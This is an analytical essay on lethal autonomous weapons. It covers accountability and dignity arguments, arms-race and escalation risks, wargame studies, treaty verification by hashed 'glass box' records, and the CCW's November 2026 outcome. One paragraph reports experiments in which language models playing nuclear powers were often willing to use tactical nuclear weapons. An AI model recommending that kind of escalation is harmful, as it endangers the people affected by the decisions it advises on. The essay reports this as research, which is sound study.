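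This analysis barely covers recklessness. An officer who deploys a weapon knowing that it does not respond to white flags does not intend to kill people who are surrendering, but is still to blame if it does. States could narrow the gap in responsibility by making reckless deployment a crime, but the gap would remain in cases where everyone had been careful.

In the statement he delivered for ICRAC in April 2018, Chengeta called any definition of human control that leaves the gap open "legally inadequate". He told states to ask how much control the law requires at each "touch point" between people and the machine, from development to use. Sparrow argues for a ban because no one would be responsible, whereas Chengeta asks for enough control that someone always is, much as the Berlin Statement had demanded one accountable human being. Under ICRAC's conditions for control, an operator would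 have seen the soldiers lay down their weapons and could have called off the attack, so a court would know whom to question.

The draft text under discussion at the CCW in 2026 adopts part of this position. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the CCW's expert group in March, welcomes a paragraph in the draft recognising that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The draft's next paragraph refers to a "chain of human command and control", and a third sets out measures to help users understand how a system functions. The campaign adds that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Ruling out machine responsibility is consistent with Sparrow's fifth premise but does not establish which person a prosecutor should charge.

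### Asaro's duty not to delegate killing

ICRAC would still object to autonomous weapons even if there were always someone to prosecute for a wrongful killing. In 2018 it called accountability necessary but "not sufficient". A court examines a killing afterwards, and usually only if it may have been unlawful. ICRAC demands that a human reflect before deciding to kill, even when the target is an enemy soldier who may lawfully be killed.

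Asaro's 2012 paper defends this demand at length, arguing that people and states have a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". He derives the duty partly from how the law works. Under the ICRC's guidance, civilians lose their protection only if their act is likely to do enough harm, causes it directly, and is designed to support one side against the other. A farmer who shoots at a thief does not meet the third condition. Asaro thinks that applying such guidance takes judgement about tactics, causes and intentions. If he means that machines lack this judgement, his claim could become false as machines improve.

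Asaro's other argument is that machines ought not to make these decisions even if they could make them well. He compares killing in war with a trial. Due process gives people the right to have other people consider whether a rule fits their case, and a state that replaced its judges with a program would take away that right, however accurate the program was. Similarly, an officer may delegate authority only to someone who can bear responsibility for it. If software ever distinguished civilians from combatants better than soldiers do, Asaro would have it advise the soldiers.

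The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Asaro quotes, reply that this is a moral principle that one "either accepts or does not". Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in the law, whose drafters assumed that combatants would be human and required them to use their judgement. But the drafters may have assumed this only because there were no other combatants. The comparison with a trial is also weak, because enemy soldiers have no right to a hearing before an attack, and the law allows an army to kill even a sleeping conscript merely for being an enemy soldier.

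Asaro's proposal that software should advise is more persuasive, because it could keep much of the gain in accuracy while leaving the decision to a human. But it takes time and needs a radio link, and the human must actually make the decision. Asaro warns that a poorly trained person who approves targets from a list, without time or information, may be "no better than an automaton".

### Target profiles and tank crews

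Asaro narrowed the argument in his statement on ethics for ICRAC in May 2025. A weapon that attacks people needs a target profile, a digital representation of the kind of person to attack. Asaro said building such profiles into a weapon in effect "pre-authorizes" the moral judgement to kill whoever fits them. He distinguished this from targeting a tank and accepting that the people inside may die. The aim of fighting is to reduce the enemy's ability to use force, and killing is only a means of doing so. In his view, a machine that targets people makes their destruction the goal. He feared that accepting such targeting of soldiers would make it more acceptable elsewhere.

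The distinction between targeting people and targeting vehicles is hard to maintain. A rifleman also aims directly at a person, and Asaro does not call that an offence against dignity, so the wrong must be that no human has made a judgement about the person killed. But no human makes that judgement about a tank's crew either when a loitering munition finds the tank on its own and kills them. Asaro could reply that whoever launched the munition had already judged that anyone inside an enemy tank is a combatant, but an officer could make the same judgement about anyone in an enemy trench.

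If machine killing violates dignity, the argument seems to cover every autonomous attack likely to kill someone, including attacks on crewed tanks and ships. It does not cover attacks on missiles, drones or empty vehicles. The two-tier approach instead draws the line around weapons aimed at people. That line has a practical justification, since tanks are easier to recognise than human fighters, but dignity alone does not justify it.

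### Sparrow's argument from respect

In his 2016 paper, Sparrow concedes more to the defenders of autonomous weapons than ICRAC does in its statements. He accepts that in restricted settings, such as attacks on ships, tanks or aircraft in a defined area, machines might identify lawful targets more reliably than people do. He then asks whether there would still be something wrong with using them.

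Sparrow's answer starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever one person intentionally does to another, even in war, must be aimed at the other as a subject. A soldier who considers whether the person in his sights is a combatant meets this condition, because he grants that the person might have a right not to be attacked. When a robot selects the target, Sparrow says, in some sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

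Sparrow then weakens his own argument. It is strongest if the robot does the killing, but a machine that is not a moral agent may be only a tool that an officer uses to kill. In that case the officer can have the relationship with the victims that Nagel requires. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably does not know who is there, and when a soldier lays a mine, nobody can know who will step on it. If respect is possible in these cases, Sparrow sees no clear reason why it should be impossible with an autonomous weapon.

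Sparrow appeals to convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes the soldier no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow argues that most people already see being killed by a robot as being treated like vermin, so using one expresses disrespect. He also uses this argument to answer the objection that a Hellfire missile does the same damage whether a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter crew fires it. The officer who launches an autonomous weapon uses the whole system to kill, he argues, and choosing that system expresses the disrespect.

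Sparrow admits that this makes the case "(much) weaker" than critics of the weapons might like, though he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty. No improvement in the machines would refute it, but it would lose most of its force if people came to regard autonomous weapons as they now regard cruise missiles.

### Artillery, landmines and cruel soldiers

An artillery shell, like an autonomous weapon, does not recognise its victims as human. ICRAC can answer that a gunner chooses where and when to fire, and that the shell does not then search for another target. This distinguishes artillery from an autonomous weapon that searches for hours, but much less from one released over a known enemy position seconds before it strikes.

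Landmines are further from human judgement than most autonomous weapons, because they do not distinguish a soldier from a child. Sparrow applied the responsibility objection to them too in 2007, when he wrote that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. His position is consistent, but it means the objection is not specific to autonomous weapons.

A soldier who taunts a prisoner before shooting him recognises the prisoner as human, and his cruelty depends on that recognition. A human decision is therefore not enough to protect dignity. ICRAC says only that a human decision is necessary, but it would be odd to hold that the prisoner's dignity is safer with this soldier than with a machine that does not shoot.

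Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, pointed out that a machine's target becomes "an object that has to be destroyed" and cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. This matters for a man facing a patrol at ten metres, who may be able to plead with the soldiers, but it matters little to people under bombardment, who cannot plead with anyone.

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield who supports a ban, discusses the dignity objection in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). She cites Heyns among those who make it and the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among the critics of relying on it. She accepts that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways, but says that other weapons and technologies do too, and that "dignity" has several meanings. Some of the complaints she reports, such as that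 Hellfire missiles cause burns and that those who launch the attack are safe, apply equally to remotely piloted drones. She advises using several kinds of objection and not relying exclusively on dignity.

### The Martens Clause and public opinion

The Martens Clause most directly connects these moral objections to the law. In cases that no treaty covers, it protects civilians and combatants under established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch (2018) traces it to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. It now appears in Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and in the preamble to the CCW.

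Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause does. Some read it as a reminder that custom still binds states where no treaty applies. Others treat humanity and public conscience as independent standards, so that a weapon that violates either is unlawful. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle view, using the two standards to interpret other rules in cases of doubt. Human Rights Watch argues that the clause applies because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Its critics reply that the clause only fills gaps in the law, and that there are few gaps to fill because the rules of distinction and proportionality already govern every weapon.

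In its April 2018 statement, ICRAC invoked only the "spirit" of the clause, which is that morality can be a strong basis for new law. This is easier to defend than a claim that the weapons are already illegal, because states can ban a weapon on moral grounds whichever reading of the clause is correct.

As evidence of public conscience, Human Rights Watch cites several surveys in which most respondents opposed the weapons, open letters from experts, and the support of 26 states for a pre-emptive ban by July 2018. It thinks the experts' letters reflect conscience better than surveys do, but the letters, like the Scientists' Call, carry only the signatures of people who agree. Sparrow also relies on a survey, and interprets respondents' hostility as a belief that robots would disrespect the people they killed. Respondents might simply have feared that the robots would malfunction.

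People who dislike killer robots in general might also accept them if an enemy already had them, or if the robots would save their own country's soldiers. Sparrow's argument depends on a settled convention against killing by machine, and opposition that changed so easily with the circumstances would not amount to one.

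## Whether autonomous weapons make war more likely, and whether a ban could work

Even if autonomous weapons broke no law and violated no one's dignity, they could make wars more common. ICRAC's *LAWS* (2015), a memorandum for CCW delegates, lists ten problems for global security, including hacking, armed groups acquiring crude copies, and the use of the weapons against peaceful protesters. Three of its claims concern war between states: leaders will use force more readily when none of their soldiers are at risk, states will race to acquire the weapons, and opposing systems may start or escalate a war by accident. The memorandum presents these as parts of a single danger, but they have different causes, and a fact that supports one can weaken another.

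Altmann and Sauer worked out the mechanisms in more detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Frank Sauer, a political scientist in Munich, is also a member of ICRAC.

### Sending machines instead of soldiers

ICRAC argues that governments that fight with machines need fewer troops in the conflict zone, so they can start using force without the consultations that sending troops requires. ICRAC says this will tempt some governments into more conflicts, harming civilians. Altmann and Sauer add that leaders, especially in democracies, face less political risk when none of their own soldiers can die.

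All of this applies whether a person or a computer selects the target. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is also out of danger, which is why the Berlin Statement wanted limits on the range, payload and numbers of such aircraft too. Autonomy adds to the effect because a drone without a radio link is harder to detect, and because a state can launch more aircraft than it has operators. Altmann and Sauer concede that a low price alone does not make a weapon more likely to be used. They think the temptation comes from combining low cost and safe soldiers with swarms that are hard to defend against.

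Some evidence supports the claim about leaders. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies finding that US presidents, national security officials and the American public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. But his own experiment supports an objection to ICRAC's argument, that putting fewer soldiers at risk can also reduce the pressure to retaliate.

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, gave 28 people with military experience half an hour to plan a response to the loss of an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a fictional ally. He divided them at random into seven teams. Four teams learned that an enemy missile had shot down a Predator drone, and three that it had shot down a crewed MC-12, killing all four people aboard. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator".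 All three of the other teams recommended strikes.

Seven teams is a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg treats the games as qualitative evidence. Still, if three of the teams had been inclined to strike back whichever aircraft they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that a random draw would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three. He also surveyed 158 US officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Real incidents fit the pattern. Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but it bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed jet a month later.

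The states that showed restraint in these cases had lost machines. A state whose sailors are killed by an autonomous weapon has the usual reasons to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg also found, in another wargame, that players may shoot down a rival's drones more readily if they expect no retaliation. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he expects drones to make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. ICRAC would then be right about the threshold for using force, but more people would not necessarily die. Ten skirmishes that kill twenty people each do less harm than one war that kills thousands, unless one of the skirmishes grows into such a war.

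### The race for speed

The arms race stems from the delay in controlling weapons remotely. A remotely controlled aircraft has to send pictures to an operator and wait for an order. An autonomous opponent skips these steps and can fire sooner. A state that suspects its rival of building autonomous weapons therefore has a reason to build them too, and the rival then has a reason to build faster ones. ICRAC calls this a "pace race". Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that his country would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but might have to reconsider if it faced a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

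Latecomers can also catch up more easily than they could with nuclear weapons, which require ores, centrifuges and a large state programme. Autonomy is mostly software, which spies can steal and anyone can copy, and much of the hardware is civilian. The price of lidar, the laser sensor in self-driving cars, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. Ten countries had armed drones in 2016, up from two in 2001. Altmann and Sauer thought any country developing such drones could also make autonomous weapons of some military use.

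Work's prediction looks sound. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, reports that President Trump vowed in his 2025 National Security Strategy that America will dominate autonomous weapons, and that in January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy for accelerating its use of AI. This is evidence that at least one great power is racing, but not that the race will end in war. Altmann and Sauer argue more modestly that a fast race leaves diplomats too little time to agree on limits.

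### How machines could start a war

In Altmann and Sauer's account of accidental war, two states in a crisis station swarms close to each other. Each swarm could destroy the other in seconds, so both armed forces let their software react to signs of attack without waiting for a person. One swarm then mistakes sun glint for a rocket flame, or malfunctions, and takes evasive action or fires. The other swarm's software classifies this as an attack and shoots back. By the time officers on either side know what has happened, a battle is under way and each government may believe that the other started it.

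Speaking for ICRAC (2016) at the CCW, Altmann said the interaction between two opposing fleets of autonomous weapons "could never be tested". A state can test its fleet against a copy of its own software, but its enemy will not share the software it would actually face.

Altmann and Sauer point to civilian algorithms that have already run out of control in this way. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped cause a collapse in American share prices, which stopped when automatic safeguards suspended trading. No authority can impose such a pause on two hostile armies. During the Cold War, people provided the safeguard. When early-warning systems reported nuclear attacks that turned out to be sunlight on clouds or a training tape, officers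 had the 10 to 30 minutes of a ballistic missile's flight to check.

The argument shows that nobody could predict the outcome of such an encounter, but not that it would escalate. For example, engineers could program a swarm to hold fire until it had lost several aircraft. But a commander who expected the enemy's swarm to win by shooting first would be reluctant to accept that program.

### The incentive to strike first

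War could also begin because a government calculates that it cannot afford to wait. Suppose that striking first would cost a state 20, being struck first would cost it 100, and peace would cost it nothing. If the chance of an attack by its rival is *p*, waiting has an expected cost of 100*p*. Striking is cheaper when

100*p* > 20, or *p* > 20%.

If both states then acquire swarms that reward surprise and cut the loss from striking first to 10, the threshold falls to 10%. A government that puts the chance of attack at 15% would have waited before but now gains by striking. Its rival can do the same calculation, so it has more reason to expect an attack and is more likely to strike as well. This is called crisis instability, and it can lead to war between two governments that both prefer peace.

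The costs are invented, and autonomous weapons could change them in other directions.

| Assumption | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new weapons | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Swarms reward surprise | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Swarms reward surprise, but the victim loses mostly machines | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| The victim's scattered swarms survive and retaliate | 40 | 100 | 40% |

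Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that instability is inevitable. He thinks the effect depends on how much speed armed forces gain from these weapons and how much control they give up to get it. Altmann and Sauer grant that commanders have their own reasons to keep control, because a fast autonomous swarm could destroy friendly forces before anyone could stop it. But they reply with Work's argument that an army may give up control anyway if it expects its rival to do so.

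The table's row with the 10% threshold describes the most dangerous case for nuclear-armed states. Altmann and Sauer suggest that swarms might attack missile launchers, command systems and antennas, or help to find submarines. Even if an attacker weren't confident of success, the possibility of it would make the other side more nervous about waiting.

### What happens in wargames

RAND, an American research institute, reported in 2020 on a wargame in which the speed of autonomous forces led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This is worrying because a state that threatens others by taking people out of the decision also removes the people who could correct a mistake. A single exploratory game shows that these effects are plausible, but not how often they would occur.

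Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, studied how people respond to an accident with an AI weapon. They asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president during a simulated crisis near the Taiwan Strait. In the first round, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training, and neither affected the recommendations. In the second round, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among China's maritime militia. The teams' responses depended on whether China then sought to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

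This suggests that an accident between machines becomes a war only if a government chooses to treat it as one. But the experts were advising the country whose weapon had misfired. A team playing China, with its own casualties to respond to, would have been a harder test. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes randomised crisis games in 2023 in which a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategies. As in the Taiwan game, the players had time to deliberate, whereas Altmann and Sauer worry mainly about what happens in the seconds before anyone can.

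Several experiments published in 2026 put language models in the place of national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models playing nuclear powers were often willing to use tactical nuclear weapons, although one did so in only 17% of open-ended scenarios. League and Dawson (2026) simulated a similar crisis between two nuclear-armed states in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and concluded that nobody knows the source of such behaviour. These results matter for governments that might take a model's advice in a crisis, but they are weak evidence about swarms, whose software decides whether to fire on an aircraft rather than whether to go to war.

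Altmann and Sauer want to keep people in the decision as a safeguard, but people can fail too. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their computer's correct identification of it as civilian. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recall the case in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), where they tested whether military training helps. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Everyone identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely than the public to misjudge how far to trust the algorithm. That is encouraging for those who want trained people to supervise weapons, but the cadets were filling in a survey and faced none of the pressure that the *Vincennes* crew did.

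### Proving that a person gave the order

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, the legal scholars who dispute Asaro's moral principle, also argue that a ban would fail. Autonomy will enter weapons gradually, through software, so inspectors will find it hard to tell a forbidden weapon from a permitted one. Unscrupulous states would cheat, putting the states that obeyed the ban at a disadvantage.

Altmann and Sauer accept much of the premise. The difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may be no more than a checkbox on a screen. No state would let foreigners read its weapons' software, and even if one did, it could change the software within minutes after inspectors left. The problem is worse if ICRAC is right about proliferation, because the features that make autonomy cheap and easy to copy also make it easy to hide.

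Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, an ICRAC working paper, had already proposed a way around this. Instead of looking for forbidden software, inspectors would check that a person had ordered each attack. The scheme uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code alone. It would work as follows:

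1. The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A sealed device on the console, whose design is public, stores a hash of this record with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box". The state keeps the record itself.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which independently notes when the weapon fires.
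4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to check the boxes and copy the codes, which reveal no military secrets.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the record, recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one.

Suppose a missile hits a lorry at 14:03:12. If the record of the order matches a hash stored at 14:03:05, the order was given seven seconds before the strike and nobody has altered the record since. If the weapon's recorder logged a launch but there is no earlier order on record, the state has to explain why.

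Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argued that the risk of exposure should be enough to deter states from using autonomous weapons. That is optimistic, because a matching hash proves that a record has not changed since the console made it, but not that the record was true in the first place. A state could stage the video or have a program issue the command, and Gubrud and Altmann admit that tying a command to a particular person is difficult. A state could also keep weapons without glass boxes. A loitering munition destroys itself and its box when it strikes, so investigators might find only wreckage and no proof of who launched it.

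Even an accurate record may show only that someone pressed a button. A record of an operator approving forty targets in ten minutes would be good evidence that nobody deliberated, which is an advantage of the scheme. But inspectors would get that evidence only after the attack, so a state that was losing a war and had secretly prepared an autonomous mode could switch it on and face them later. Gubrud and Altmann think their measures would suffice for weapons aimed at people and minor military targets, but that weapons of strategic importance may need stronger ones.

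The two-tier treaty that ICRAC later supported would also make violations harder to prove. Under a general ban with a few defensive exceptions, a strike without a human order would usually be a violation. If a treaty allowed some weapons to find and attack tanks on their own, investigators would also have to establish what the weapon was programmed to target and what limits its operator had set. The glass boxes could record those settings, but the 2013 design does not include this.

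Gubrud and Altmann respond to the worry about cheating by arguing that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has any means of verification. But those weapons offer much less military advantage than ICRAC itself expects from autonomous ones. A better reply is that a powerful autonomous force would need large-scale development and testing, which is hard to hide from foreign intelligence services. The risk of detection would not stop an armed group from converting a few drones, but it would make it harder to secretly prepare the large swarms that threaten stability between states.

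A state may also benefit from some restraint even if its rivals refuse it. Breaking Defense reports that expert players in a tabletop game by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for uncrewed craft even if China rejected or broke them. Fewer accidents would be worth having whether or not China complied. This argument works for rules about avoiding collisions, but less well for a ban on weapons that might decide a battle.

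### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's review conference, which closed on 21 November 2026, agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of the year.

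*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the text shrank. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his reading of motives is partisan. He writes that a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Over the final night, supporters gave up the word "protocol", hoping to win over Russia and the United States. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by 3:30 in the morning.

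According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the United States, China and Russia resist a treaty because they want to preserve flexibility and a military edge. The legal argument against a treaty is that international humanitarian law already suffices. That argument influenced the drafts in Geneva, which at one stage would have had the new instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. The argument does not address ICRAC's concern about stability, because weapons that spare civilians can still start a war.

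Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Elke Schwarz, who had delivered ICRAC's 2018 statement on human control, called it a "damp squib outcome". Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. The General Assembly, which ICRAC has preferred since 2024, could start negotiations despite Russia's objections. But a treaty made there would bind only the states that joined it, and Anderson and Waxman's objection would apply in full.

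Autonomous weapons are already in use, though apparently not on a large scale. Activists cited by ABC News say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in conflict zones in a few instances. Such use cannot test the claim about accidental war, because the countries involved are already fighting. But it does change ICRAC's request, which in 2014 was for a pre-emptive ban. By 2028, negotiators may have to persuade armies to give up weapons they have come to rely on in battle.
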